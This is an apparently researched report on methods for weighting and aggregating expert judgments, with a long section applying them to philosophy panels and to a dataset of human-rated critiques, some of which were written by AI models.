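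| | Median calibration score | Median information score | Median combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the experts' points, equal weights | 0.10 | 1.51 | 0.14 |
| Averaging distributions, equal weights | 0.36 | 1.14 | 0.41 |
| Averaging distributions, performance weights with a cut-off | 0.36 | 1.56 to 1.68 | 0.50 to 0.60 |

Performance weights did not improve calibration, but they produced narrower ranges. Averaging distributions instead of points affected the combined score more than weighting did, and it takes almost no extra work. Averaged points scored poorly partly because zeros caused scoring problems on two questions, and adjusting for this reduced the gap. The best guesses of some weighted groups were less accurate than the median individual's. These comparisons used the same 13 questions to set the weights and to test them, so they probably overstate how well performance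 weights work.

Hemming and colleagues conclude that weighting can help but is not guaranteed to, and that whether it is worth the effort depends on the decision. The effort could be justified for the Great Lakes study because the fisheries are extremely valuable and mismanagement might end in court. Cooke and Goossens say that most of their studies took between one and three person-months. Writing seed questions is hard even in a well-monitored field. Hemming and colleagues struggled to find questions about the Great Barrier Reef whose answers would arrive within three to six months. If organisers use existing data instead, experts working from home may look up the answers.

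Colson and Cooke also found that, in the 33 studies, performance weights had a larger advantage on new questions when at least one expert was well calibrated. The number of experts made no clear difference. But the organiser learns whether the panel has a well-calibrated expert only after running the test.

The test has some value even if the weights barely change the result. Instead of relying only on the experts' credentials, the client can see whether the panel's ranges contained the truth about as often as they should have, and can choose equal weights if they did just as well.

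### What the model does about independence

The classical model limits contact between experts but does not eliminate it. In a typical study, the experts first meet to discuss the issues, learn how the scoring works and practise on about five seed questions. The organiser then interviews each of them alone. Their judgments are procedurally independent as long as nobody reveals an estimate at the meeting. On a philosophy panel, even a casual remark that the third step of an argument is hopeless would reveal one. After the interviews, the experts don't have to defend their answers or reach agreement, because the answers are combined by a formula that all parties accepted in advance.

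The formula does not correct for correlated errors, however. It scores each expert's calibration separately, so two experts with the same blind spot both receive full weight. Suppose three experts are equally well calibrated and equally informative, so each gets a third of the weight. If two of them learned the subject from the same teacher and always make the same error, that error gets two-thirds of the weight. If each expert's error has variance s², and the third expert's error is independent of the pair's, the variance of the panel's average is (2/3)²s² + (1/3)²s², or 0.56s². Giving the pair half the weight between them would reduce it to 0.5s². The difference is small here, but if nine of ten experts shared the error, the variance would be 0.82s² with equal weights and 0.5s² if the nine had half the weight between them.

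Seed questions can expose an error that most of the experts share, if the questions happen to cover it. In a study of how quickly radioactive particles settle out of the air, the true value was above the equally weighted panel's median on 13 of 14 seeds. One would expect this if most of the eight experts were making the same mistake, although the seeds were similar to each other and may not count as 14 separate tests. The equally weighted panel had a calibration score of 0.001. One expert scored 0.52 and received all the weight, which kept what looks like a shared error out of the panel's result.

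It could do so only because someone on the panel had avoided the error. In another study, of how radioactive material moves through soil, all four experts did so badly on 31 seed questions that no weighting could make up for it. Cooke and Goossens found no satisfactory explanation and put it down to bad luck and the small number of experts. A shared misconception would have produced much the same results. If a misconception affects only the target questions, the seed questions won't reveal it, and the experts who share it can all earn excellent scores.

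On the 40 panels discussed earlier, the average correlation between experts was 0.39, so twelve experts were equivalent to little more than two independent ones. Performance weighting can reduce this effective number further. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, one version of the model gave all the weight to a single expert, which left no other judgments to offset that expert's errors on the target questions.

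Hanea and Nane report an unexplained case from a defence study. Three experts tied for the best possible calibration score on 13 seed questions, yet their weighted combination did worse than any of them alone. The cut-off couldn't separate them because their calibration was identical. Two of the experts had medians with a correlation of 0.55, while the other two pairs had slightly negative correlations. Removing one member of the correlated pair restored the panel's score, but removing the other did not, so correlation is at best part of the explanation. Hanea and Nane suspect that some pattern of dependence was responsible but do not know which.

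An organiser could in principle adjust the weights for correlation, but twelve experts form 66 pairs, and ten or fifteen seed questions are far too few to estimate 66 correlations. The adjusted weights might well be even less stable than the original weights.

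## Scoring judges when no answer key exists

Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. The questions put to a philosophy panel seldom have known answers, so an organiser who wants to weight philosophers unequally has to score them on something else. This could be their answers to checkable philosophy questions, their predictions of what other philosophers will say, their agreement with the rest of the panel, or their consistency. None of these measures whether a philosopher is right about an open question.

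### Checkable questions within philosophy

Some of a philosopher's routine tasks have answers that an organiser can check. One is deciding whether an argument is formally valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. A logician can settle this with a proof, or by describing a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Another is checking whether Hume wrote what an AI-generated text attributes to him. The organiser can also insert an equivocation into a published argument and see which judges find it.

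Judgments about whether a known counterexample applies are harder to score. Suppose a text defines knowledge as true belief supported by good evidence. A woman reads the time from a clock that, unknown to her, stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief about the time is true and she has good evidence for it, so she meets the definition. But the counterexample works only if she doesn't know the time, and the organiser's main ground for saying she doesn't is that most philosophers agree. An organiser who wants a checkable question should ask only whether the case meets the definition.

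Nobody appears to have tested whether philosophers who do well on such questions are better judges of open ones. Studies in other fields give the idea modest support. Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, gave people a quiz on a subject and then had them predict events in it. Students in the top fifth on a football quiz predicted 54.9 percent of games correctly, compared with 52.8 percent for all students. Before the 2018 US midterm elections, the best scorers on a politics quiz predicted 67.0 percent of races correctly, compared with 60.8 percent for everyone. But the best scorers' majority vote was correct in 79.6 percent of races, hardly better than the 79.1 percent for everyone's majority vote.

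Participants in the Rotterdam replication workshop could take a quiz on statistics and research methods beforehand. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021) cites an analysis that also found only a weak correlation between their quiz scores and the accuracy of their predictions.

A quiz can also be too easy to show which experts are better. In the election study, 116 of the 309 participants got full marks, and professional philosophers might do the same on a test of validity. Harder questions would help, but the organiser would need a lot of them. According to Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, it takes about 100 questions to distinguish skilled forecasters from lucky ones.

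Seed questions of this kind don't affect procedural independence, because each expert answers them alone, but they could make the panel's errors more alike. If the weights favour people trained in formal logic, the panel will rely on judges who may all overlook the same informal problems. So such a test is better for excluding people than for ranking them. A philosopher who can't identify an argument's claims shouldn't be judging it, but one who answers 95 out of 100 validity questions correctly is not clearly a better judge of premises than one who answers 90.

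### Answers that are more popular than expected

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a way to find the right answer even when most people are wrong. Each person answers a question and also predicts what percentage of the group will give each answer. The group then adopts the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than its members predicted.

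For example, a group might be asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be outnumbered. So "no" gets more votes than the group predicted, and the rule selects it.

To see why this should work, suppose that 90 percent of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60 percent would if it were not. People know both figures but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict a yes vote between 60 and 90 percent. In a large group, the actual yes vote will be close to 90 percent if Philadelphia is the capital, which is above the predictions, and close to 60 percent if it is not, which is below them.

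Suppose that eight of twelve philosophers say an argument succeeds and, on average, predict that 90 percent of the panel will say so. The other four say it fails and predict that 75 percent will say it succeeds. The average prediction is (8 × 90 + 4 × 75)/12, or 85 percent, but only 67 percent of the panel say it succeeds, so the surprisingly popular answer is that the argument fails.

This is the right result if the four noticed an equivocation that the others missed. In Scientific American's *Hive Mind*, Prelec describes crowds in which some evidence is widely known and other evidence is concentrated in small groups. But the four could produce exactly the same numbers if they belong to a school that rejects every argument of this type and know that most philosophers disagree with them.

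Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, skin lesions and the prices of artworks, and it made 21.3 percent fewer errors than majority vote. It helped a lot with art. The average art professional had a 30 percent chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but the professionals' majority vote did so only 10 percent of the time. Each professional knew that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for every voter. The rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price to about 25 percent.

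Rutchick and colleagues found smaller gains when people were predicting future events:

| | Events | Correct by majority vote | Correct by surprisingly popular rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football, all students | 216 | 116.5 | 111 |
| Football, top quiz scorers | 216 | 127.5 | 130 |
| Elections, top quiz scorers | 110 | 87.5 | 91 |
| Basketball, knowledgeable fans and students | 465 | 306.5 | 313 |

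Ties count as half. The rule did slightly better than majority vote among people who knew the subject, but worse among the football students as a whole.

### Trying the rule on philosophy

An existing survey shows what results the rule would give for philosophy itself. In 2009, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked philosophers for their views on 30 questions and also asked some of them to predict the results. Their paper, *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*, reports that philosophers often misjudged their colleagues' views, for instance by predicting an even split on a question that actually split about 70 to 30.

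The surprisingly popular view is also the majority view on most questions, but not on physicalism, the view that the mind is physical. On average, 216 philosophers at leading departments predicted that 72.4 percent of their peers would accept physicalism. The actual figure was 67.6 percent, according to the fuller analysis in *What Philosophers Believe*. Because support was lower than predicted, the surprisingly popular view is that physicalism is false. The rule would also overturn the majority's preference for empiricism over rationalism (predicted 66.5 percent, actual 55.7) and, by only 1.2 points, its support for naturalism.

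Few physicalists would change their minds because of this. They could reasonably reply that non-physicalists may be surprisingly common because philosophers are bad at guessing what their colleagues think, rather than because non-physicalists have noticed something others missed. Individual predictions in the survey were off by about 15 points on average. The theorem behind the rule assumes that people predict by reasoning correctly from evidence, which these philosophers evidently didn't do.

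Predictions also stop being useful once people know the results. PhilPapers, the philosophy database that hosts the surveys, planned no predictions for its 2020 survey because the results of the first survey were already well known. A panel's organiser should therefore collect predictions along with the first-round judgments, before giving any feedback. Predictions made privately don't affect procedural independence.

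### The Bayesian truth serum

The surprisingly popular rule chooses an answer for the group. Prelec's earlier method, the Bayesian truth serum, uses the same two questions to score each person. Neville and Williams (2025), in *Does Truth Pay?*, set out the formula, which adds two parts:

information score = ln(actual share giving your answer / geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share)

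prediction score = sum over the answers of actual share × ln(your predicted share / actual share)

The information score is positive if your answer is more common than people predicted. The prediction score is zero if your prediction is perfect and negative otherwise. The organiser can give the prediction score more or less weight, but here the two count equally. If the philosophers in each camp all make the same prediction, the panel of twelve scores as follows:

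| Verdict | Philosophers | Predicted share for "succeeds" | Information score | Prediction score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument succeeds | 8 | 90% | −0.24 | −0.20 | −0.44 |
| Argument fails | 4 | 75% | 0.90 | −0.02 | 0.88 |

Prelec designed the score to reward honesty. In theory, if everyone else is honest and reasons correctly from shared starting assumptions, each person expects to score highest by answering honestly. Neville and Williams say the method takes advantage of people's tendency to overestimate how common their own views are. But philosophers in the 2009 survey underestimated support for their own views, by 2.5 points on average. This may only be because most of them held majority views, and the profession tended to underestimate support for those views.

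Experiments on the Bayesian truth serum have given mixed results. Neville and Williams cite a large study in which it worked for reports of coin flips and dice rolls. In their own experiment with 877 people, they expected participants under the truth serum to admit to more socially undesirable attitudes, but the participants admitted to fewer. Schoenegger and Verheyen, in *Taking A Closer Look At The Bayesian Truth Serum*, had earlier failed to replicate a favourable result from experimental philosophy. Dishonesty is probably not the main problem on a philosophy panel anyway, because an honest philosopher can still overlook an equivocation.

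*Peer prediction* covers methods that score people by how well their answers predict other people's. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies these methods to language models' answers, typically 300 to 1,000 words long, and uses answer keys only to check how well the scores work. A philosophy panel would have no answer key for that check.

### Rewarding experts for predicting another panel

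In reciprocal scoring, an organiser divides experts into separate groups and rewards each expert for giving an answer close to the other group's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, developed the method for questions that nobody can resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would have prevented. In their model, every expert gets an independent and unbiased hint about the truth. An expert's best guess about the others' answers is then also their best guess about the truth, so rewarding them for predicting the others gives them a reason to work out the right answer.

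The forecasters could also earn the prize without doing the work. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who each estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century and win only if their answers match. They could all do careful research and say 500 million, or all say zero. Nobody gains by changing their answer alone, so both outcomes are stable. *Theorist Toolbox* describes this as a general weakness of peer prediction, because honest answers are one equilibrium among many and uninformative ones can pay at least as well. Karger and colleagues propose solving this by including at least one person whom the others know to be conscientious.

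A study of reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting another panel's forecasts, recruited 1,284 people online to forecast things like oil prices and Covid-19 cases a few weeks ahead. One group could win a prize for accuracy and another, the reciprocal group, for matching a panel of superforecasters. On the main measure, the two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a group with no incentive to be accurate. On a second measure, which accounted for forecasters' uncertainty, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. But the superforecasters were themselves competing for an accuracy prize, so the reciprocal group was predicting people who had a reason to get the answer right. If two panels of philosophers predicted each other, neither could compete for such a prize, because their questions have no answer key.

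In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters that had no contact with each other estimated how much various policies would reduce US deaths from Covid-19 in 2020. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for total deaths that year was 280,000, and the actual figure was almost 379,000. Their median for 2021 was about 110,000, but the United States had already recorded nearly 317,000 by late September. Agreement between the teams evidently didn't prevent a large error in the same direction.

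Reciprocal scoring can also reward experts for hiding what they know. Suppose a philosopher would score an argument 40 because of an equivocation, but expects the other panel to miss it and give a median score of 70. If the penalty is the squared distance from that median, the philosopher expects to lose 900 points by answering honestly and none by answering 70. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information internally, so that someone on the other team will probably find the same evidence. If each person has a 10 percent chance of finding it, a team of 50 will miss it 0.5 percent of the time (0.9 to the fiftieth power), while a panel of six will miss it 53 percent of the time.

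In the second study, 7 of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards said they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their beliefs, though usually not by much. Their forecasts could still be procedurally independent, since they didn't know the other team's answers. A philosopher may likewise defer to the view they expect most colleagues to hold, and a sealed record won't reveal it.

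A gentler option is to leave verdicts unrewarded and give more weight to experts who predict others' answers well. Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020), in *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, propose an algorithm that uses these predictions to find good forecasters who have no track record. In philosophy, this could favour one side of a dispute, because experts may predict their colleagues' answers well as a result of belonging to the majority. The philosophers who best predicted the 2009 survey results tended to be younger, to have PhDs from the United States and to accept certain popular views, such as that some knowledge is independent of experience.

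A mistake that everyone shares would pass all of these tests. Suppose all twelve philosophers accept the same false premise, say the argument succeeds and predict that 90 percent of the panel will agree. The actual figure is 100 percent, so "succeeds" is surprisingly popular. All twelve get the same truth-serum score, so nobody's judgment counts for less. If a second panel accepts the same premise, the two panels will predict each other well and earn high reciprocal scores. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that their rule selects the answer that best fits the available evidence, which may be wrong if that evidence is misleading. They suggest stating this limit in the question, for example by beginning it with "given current evidence".

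Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using reciprocal scoring to assess how insightful an explanation is. Philosophy panels make a similar judgment, so the method might be worth trying there. Experts could first lock their own verdicts and then, as a separate question, predict a second panel's verdicts. Any reward would depend only on the prediction.

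### Weighting experts by agreement

An organiser could also give more weight to experts whose scores are close to the panel's average. This makes sense if most of the experts are competent and their errors are unrelated, because the average will then be near the truth, and so will scores close to it.

Weighting experts by how close their scores are to the panel's median works badly when one expert has seen what the others missed. Suppose an argument deserves a score of 20 because of an equivocation. One philosopher notices and gives it 20, while the other eleven give it 70. With equal weights, the average is 65.8. If the organiser sets each weight at 100 minus the distance from the median, the dissenter's weight is 50 and everyone else's is 100. The average rises to 67.8, which is further from the correct score. If the organiser carries the weights over to later arguments, a philosopher who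 keeps finding flaws that others miss will keep losing influence.

Weighting experts by agreement also favours those who make similar errors. A philosopher from a different tradition may be valuable because they don't share the panel's usual mistakes, but this makes them more likely to disagree with the panel and lose weight. So the weighting can lower the effective number of experts even if everyone answered privately.

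Hanea and colleagues' results suggest that outliers can be worth keeping. The researchers compared 21 ways of combining probability estimates, and the median, which largely ignores outliers, was often among the worst. They suggest that people who keep an unusual estimate after a discussion may have good reasons for it.

An organiser who compares experts with accepted opinion outside the panel must choose whose opinion to use. In the 2009 survey, only 21 percent of specialists in the philosophy of religion favoured atheism, compared with 87 percent of other philosophers. The specialists may know the arguments better, or believers may be more likely to choose the specialty. An organiser who scored philosophers against either group would be taking a side in the dispute the panel was supposed to judge.

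### Checking whether experts agree with themselves

An organiser can test an expert's consistency without knowing the right answers or comparing experts with one another. For example, the organiser can give a philosopher the same argument twice, some weeks apart, with different examples and the premises in a different order. If the philosopher scores it 75 the first time and 30 the second, at least one score is badly off, unless the philosopher learned something in between or the changes altered the argument itself. The organiser should ask for the philosopher's reasons before counting the difference against them.

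A judge's consistency sets an upper limit on their accuracy. In the standard statistical theory of tests, if a judge scores the same arguments on two occasions and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.49, neither set can have a correlation with the correct scores higher than the square root of 0.49, which is 0.7. But consistency doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy. A philosopher who gives high scores to arguments whose conclusions they like, and low scores to the rest, could be perfectly consistent and still be unable to tell which arguments succeed.

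The organiser can also check whether an expert's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. Suppose a philosopher agrees that an argument is valid and gives each of its two premises a 90 percent chance of being true. The chance that at least one premise is false is then at most 20 percent, so the philosopher must give the conclusion at least 80 percent. If they give it 40 percent, they have made a mistake, but the check can't show where. In their online study, Karger and colleagues excluded 72 people who gave logically impossible forecasts on at least two questions.

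But probabilities can be coherent and still wrong. A philosopher who is certain of a false premise can reason validly to a false conclusion and be just as certain of it. Although coherence checks give experts no reason to conform, since they don't reward agreement, they can't detect a shared error, because a whole panel can reason consistently from the same false premise. An organiser can reasonably return inconsistent answers to an expert for correction, but should be slow to give extra weight to the most consistent expert.

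### Should every expert count equally?

Equal weights are the sensible default because the alternatives offer little benefit. Hanea and colleagues tried weighting experts by measures including their quiz scores, the variety of their reasons, the width of their ranges and how much they changed their minds. On the replication estimates, the 15 methods in their main comparison had average Brier scores between 0.11 and 0.15, and they considered such differences too small for a firm ranking. They concluded that it was unclear whether such weighting was worthwhile. Equal weights are also easy to pre-register and give the organiser fewer opportunities to favour a preferred conclusion.

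The same study gives evidence against simple averaging. On each of its three datasets, the simple average was among the worst methods on at least two of four measures. The best method overall also weighted everyone equally, but then moved the average closer to 0 or 100 percent. With the setting used for the replication estimates, an average of 70 percent becomes about 94. This adjustment helps when most people are on the right side of 50 percent, as they were in these studies. The researchers chose the setting using known outcomes, which a philosophy panel doesn't have. If the panel's members share a mistake, the adjustment will make the panel more confident in it.

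A stronger objection is that equal weights aren't neutral. They give a careless reader as much influence as a careful one, and a school of thought influence in proportion to how many of its members the organiser invited. If nine of the twelve philosophers belong to one school, that school has three-quarters of the weight. An organiser who chooses equal weights therefore still has to justify whom they invited, and should decide in advance which failures on checkable questions will exclude a panellist.

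## Asking a panel about philosophical arguments

An organiser who can't score philosophers against an answer key can still choose what to ask them. Suppose an AI system has written an argument that the mind is physical, and the organiser asks twelve philosophers whether the conclusion is true. Most of them will have made up their minds years ago. In the 2009 survey, physicalists outnumbered non-physicalists by about two to one, so a panel drawn from its respondents would probably favour the conclusion before reading the argument, and the result would mainly reflect whom the organiser had invited.

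The organiser could instead ask whether a particular objection defeats the argument's second premise. A physicalist can admit that it does, because there are other arguments for physicalism, and an opponent of physicalism can admit that it doesn't. Panellists' views on physicalism may still influence their answers but no longer determine them.

For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues collected more than a thousand judgments of this kind and measured how closely the raters agreed.

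### Why objections are easier to judge than conclusions

Cooper and colleagues call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the right answer or an accepted method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Philosophers have settled few of their major debates, but opposing sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach those.

In one of their examples, Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being. Bob could object that our intuitions about right and wrong depend on more than consequences, as the trolley problem suggests. He could also object that utilitarianism has problems if the amount of well-being is infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can agree that both objections are sensible, that the first is more central and that the second is harder to dispute. They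 can also agree that the second barely matters if Alice meant only finite cases.

An objection's value therefore depends on what the other side has already said. Cooper and colleagues argue that raters find an argument easier to judge in the context of existing arguments, and sometimes easier still if they judge one aspect at a time.

### The dataset and its rubric

The dataset consists of texts that defend a position and critiques of those texts. The 442 positions cover subjects including ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind, AI safety and politics. The researchers took most of them from books, magazines, blogs and online forums, but 68 were written mainly by AI models. Models also wrote 478 of the 951 critiques. The researchers looked for critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed, so that the dataset would include hard cases.

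Six people produced 1,458 ratings. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and Caspar Oesterheld, the next most active rater, rated 211, so most critiques have only one rater. Rating a critique of a short text took about 5 to 15 minutes.

The raters scored each critique from 0 to 1 on seven scales. The scales are easiest to understand from an example. Philosophers have long debated whether anyone can derive a moral conclusion, an "ought", from purely factual premises. One position in the dataset claims to do it:

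1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

Critique A objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Critique B objects that the second premise is a moral claim in disguise. Oesterheld, Cooper and Linh Chi Nguyen, in that order, gave them these scores:

| Scale | What it measures | Critique A | Critique B |
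|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0, 0, 0.10 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0.20, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can tell what it means | 1, 1, 1 | 0.90, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
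| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Critique A fails because the first premise only states what Aunt Dahlia believes, which is a fact about her even if the belief is moral. Critique B succeeds because, if everything she believes is true, we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do. A rater can see this without deciding whether some other argument could derive an "ought" from an "is". Critique A is still tempting enough that Claude Opus 4, an AI model from 2025, gave it 0.9 overall.

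One pair of scores also breaks the rubric's rule that a critique with no correctness must have no strength. Nguyen gave Critique A 0 for correctness and 0.10 for strength. An organiser could set up the scoring form to reject such pairs.

A critique's centrality is the proportion by which a position's conclusion would become less likely if the claims the critique attacks were false. Suppose a position holds that X and Y are independent, that each is 50 percent likely, and that either would make Z true, so Z is 75 percent likely. If X is false, the probability of Z falls to 50 percent, a third lower, so a critique that attacks X has a centrality of about a third. Strength is the share of a reader's confidence in the attacked claims that the critique should remove. Centrality times strength is the share of the whole position that the critique refutes. Raters start from this product when choosing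 the overall score, then adjust it for things like insight and errors.

The product of centrality and strength is more reliable than either rating alone, because raters often can't tell a strong attack on a minor claim from a weak attack on a major one. For one critique of approval voting, a system in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, Cooper gave 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, while Lukas Finnveden gave 0.34 and 0.94. Their products are close, at 0.34 and 0.32, even though they seem to disagree about both ratings.

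The rubric also discourages deference. A critique gets a strength of zero if its only point is that most philosophers reject a view, and a low score if it merely expresses disagreement.

A panel can't work out whether a position is true by combining these scores. If one critique refutes 30 percent of an argument and another refutes 50 percent, multiplying 0.7 by 0.5 to conclude that 35 percent survives assumes that the critiques are independent. If both attack the same premise for similar reasons, the second may add almost nothing to the first. The scores also omit any decisive objection that nobody has raised. An organiser who needs a verdict on the whole argument has to ask for one separately.

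### The rating test

To find out how much the ratings depended on who gave them, Cooper and colleagues asked six people to rate the same 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four rated all of them, a fifth rated the first 43 and a sixth the first 23. At first, none of them saw the others' ratings. They then discussed and revised their ratings for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and for some more time in writing. Their instructions were to respond to the others' reasons, and not to change a rating only because others disagreed.

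The researchers needed a single number for how far apart two ratings were. They took the absolute difference on each scale and calculated a weighted average:

distance = 0.5 × difference in overall score
+ 0.2 × difference in centrality × strength
+ 0.1 × difference in correctness
+ 0.1 × difference in clarity
+ 0.05 × difference in dead weight
+ 0.05 × difference in single issue

If the rating used as the standard gives a critique a clarity score below 0.5, only the clarity and overall scores count, with equal weight, because someone who can't understand a critique can't rate its other qualities reliably.

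One of the largest disagreements was over a critique of the argument that poverty does not reduce people's freedom because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs to someone whose government removes their legs at birth. Both face the same constraint for almost their whole lives, so it seems odd to say that only the second is unfree to walk. Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall and Oesterheld gave it 0.78. The distance between their ratings is about 0.40, which is the sum of 0.215 (half the difference in their overall scores), 0.106 for the product, 0.061 for correctness and 0.014 for clarity.

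Most of the ratings were much closer than that. The researchers averaged everyone's final ratings of each critique and measured how far each rater was from that average:

| | All 52 critiques | Critiques that all six rated |
|---|---|---|
| First ratings | 0.081 to 0.127 | 0.064 to 0.149 |
| Final ratings | 0.058 to 0.069 | 0.044 to 0.065 |

Each range runs from the rater closest to the average to the one farthest from it. A rater who differs from the average by 0.1 on the overall score and 0.05 on the product, and matches it on everything else, has a distance of 0.06. So by the end, raters typically differed from the average by no more than about a tenth of the scale.

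### What the raters disagreed about

Large differences in the first ratings most often arose because raters read a text differently or had different standards for how much detail a critique needs to refute a position. Some disagreements were more substantive, such as whether a line of argument was basically right. Raters also differed on correctness because they had misjudged by eye what share of a critique's claims was true, which was usually easy to fix.

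Discussion reduced most of the large disagreements to a gap of at most 0.3 between any two raters. In one case, raters held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true but ended up largely agreeing on how strong the critique was, which is what an organiser would hope for when asking about arguments instead of conclusions.

Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. In another, about the missing legs, they had different intuitions about freedom.

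The third was about whether whoever wrote the position had already taken the objection into account. The position is that the state should make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, moving households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live. Oesterheld gave the critique 0.13 overall and Alexander Kastner gave it 0.70. A rater might think the critique adds nothing, because anyone who proposes forced relocation presumably knows that it restricts people's choices. Another might think it identifies a serious gap, because the position includes no explanation of why equality should outweigh that freedom.

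### How much the agreement shows

Cooper and colleagues kept every original rating, so others can compare the ratings from before and after discussion. The procedure also had each rater give first ratings independently of the others.

The final figures overstate the agreement, however, because each rater's own rating is part of the average. If one of four raters gives a critique 0.8 and the other three give it 0.4, the average is 0.5, so the first rater is 0.3 from the average but 0.4 from the other raters. With four to six raters, a rater's distance from the others' average is between a fifth and a third larger than the distance from the overall average. The raters also chose their final ratings after hours of discussion, so the average might reflect a shared mistake or one person's persuasiveness.

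Comparing experts' ratings directly, without using the average, is a better guide to how closely two experts agree before they talk. Across the wider dataset, Oesterheld's, Kastner's and Nguyen's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques by an average of 0.139 to 0.159.

Discussion may not have caused all of the convergence. Before the meetings, Cooper double-checked most of her ratings in the test. Her average distance from the eventual average was 0.123 before this check and 0.077 after it, so most of her movement toward that average came before she heard from her colleagues. Unlike the other raters, she could see ratings from the best AI judges while she checked, but she thought that double-checking mattered much more than seeing the AI ratings. As in some of the RAND experiments, rechecking one's own ratings may produce much of the effect of a second round.

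The test also doesn't show that people agree more about arguments than about conclusions, because the researchers didn't ask the raters to score the conclusions. An organiser could easily check this by asking each panellist to score both privately and comparing the spread of scores.

All six raters came from one research circle, and four of them wrote the paper. One of the positions was a blog post by Oesterheld. People with similar training tend to read arguments in similar ways and miss similar things, so a more varied panel might have disagreed more. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results, particularly on critiques that appeal to intuition.

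Raters could also often guess who had written a critique, even though the form hid the source. AI-written critiques were often recognisable, and they were disproportionately weak. The long critiques the researchers wrote themselves were almost always strong. A rater who recognised the style could have predicted the score without following the argument.

People disagree about whether readers should ignore who wrote a text. *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026) argues that if a human expert wrote a text, that is evidence that its view is worth thinking about, even if an AI model could have produced exactly the same words. This is a reasonable way to decide what to read, but it matters much less once a panel has agreed to read a text and has to decide whether an objection defeats a premise, because the panel can check the objection itself.

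People's opinions about AI can differ from their judgments of particular texts. In *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (2025), Yibo Meng and colleagues had philosophers rate anonymous answers by human experts and an AI system each year. By the end of the study, the philosophers rated the AI's answers higher than the humans'. Weinberg reports in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (2026) that 16 philosophy scholars took part over three years and drew sharper boundaries around "genuinely philosophical thinking" as they came to recognise the AI's formal competence. If the researchers had asked only whether AI can do philosophy, they would have missed how highly these philosophers rated its answers.

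Cooper and colleagues also used the human ratings to test AI judges. On the 52 critiques, the ratings from GPT-5, the best model they tried, were 0.169 from the final average, further than any human rater's first ratings. But GPT-5 did not contribute to that average, and the scores are from 2025, so they don't describe current models. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) found that models match or exceed human experts at identifying morally relevant facts and weighing moral considerations.

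### Making the question precise enough

Many of the disagreements came from different readings, so an organiser can prevent some of them by settling what the argument is before anyone scores it. Some AI systems may make this easier. Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a prototype called Pensatura that records each argument's premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion. That claim can have its own grounds and objections, so a panel could score an objection to the second premise separately from an objection to the inference. For an ordinary essay, the organiser would have to write out the premises and ask the panellists to check them against the text before scoring.

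The panellists also need to know how much background to assume. One position in the dataset is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. On this view, the two cases differ because the deaf child would otherwise not have existed, whereas the newborn would have been able to hear. Many people initially find the view plausible, but philosophers have published serious objections to it, and a rater could score the critique either as it stands or after considering those objections. Cooper and colleagues tried to balance the two approaches but didn't always agree on how. A panel could avoid the problem by asking for both scores, or by giving everyone the same list of published objections to consider.

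One of the rubric's rules needs changing for a panel that judges AI-generated positions. The rule is that if a position is ambiguous, raters give most weight to the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. This protects authors from critics who attack a careless reading, but it also rewards vagueness. Suppose a critique refutes one reading of an AI-generated argument but not another, equally plausible one. The critique gets a very low score, so the argument appears to survive, although its author never had to choose between the readings. The rubric measures the critique's clarity but not the position's. A panel should score both, and it could also rate the critique separately against each reading.

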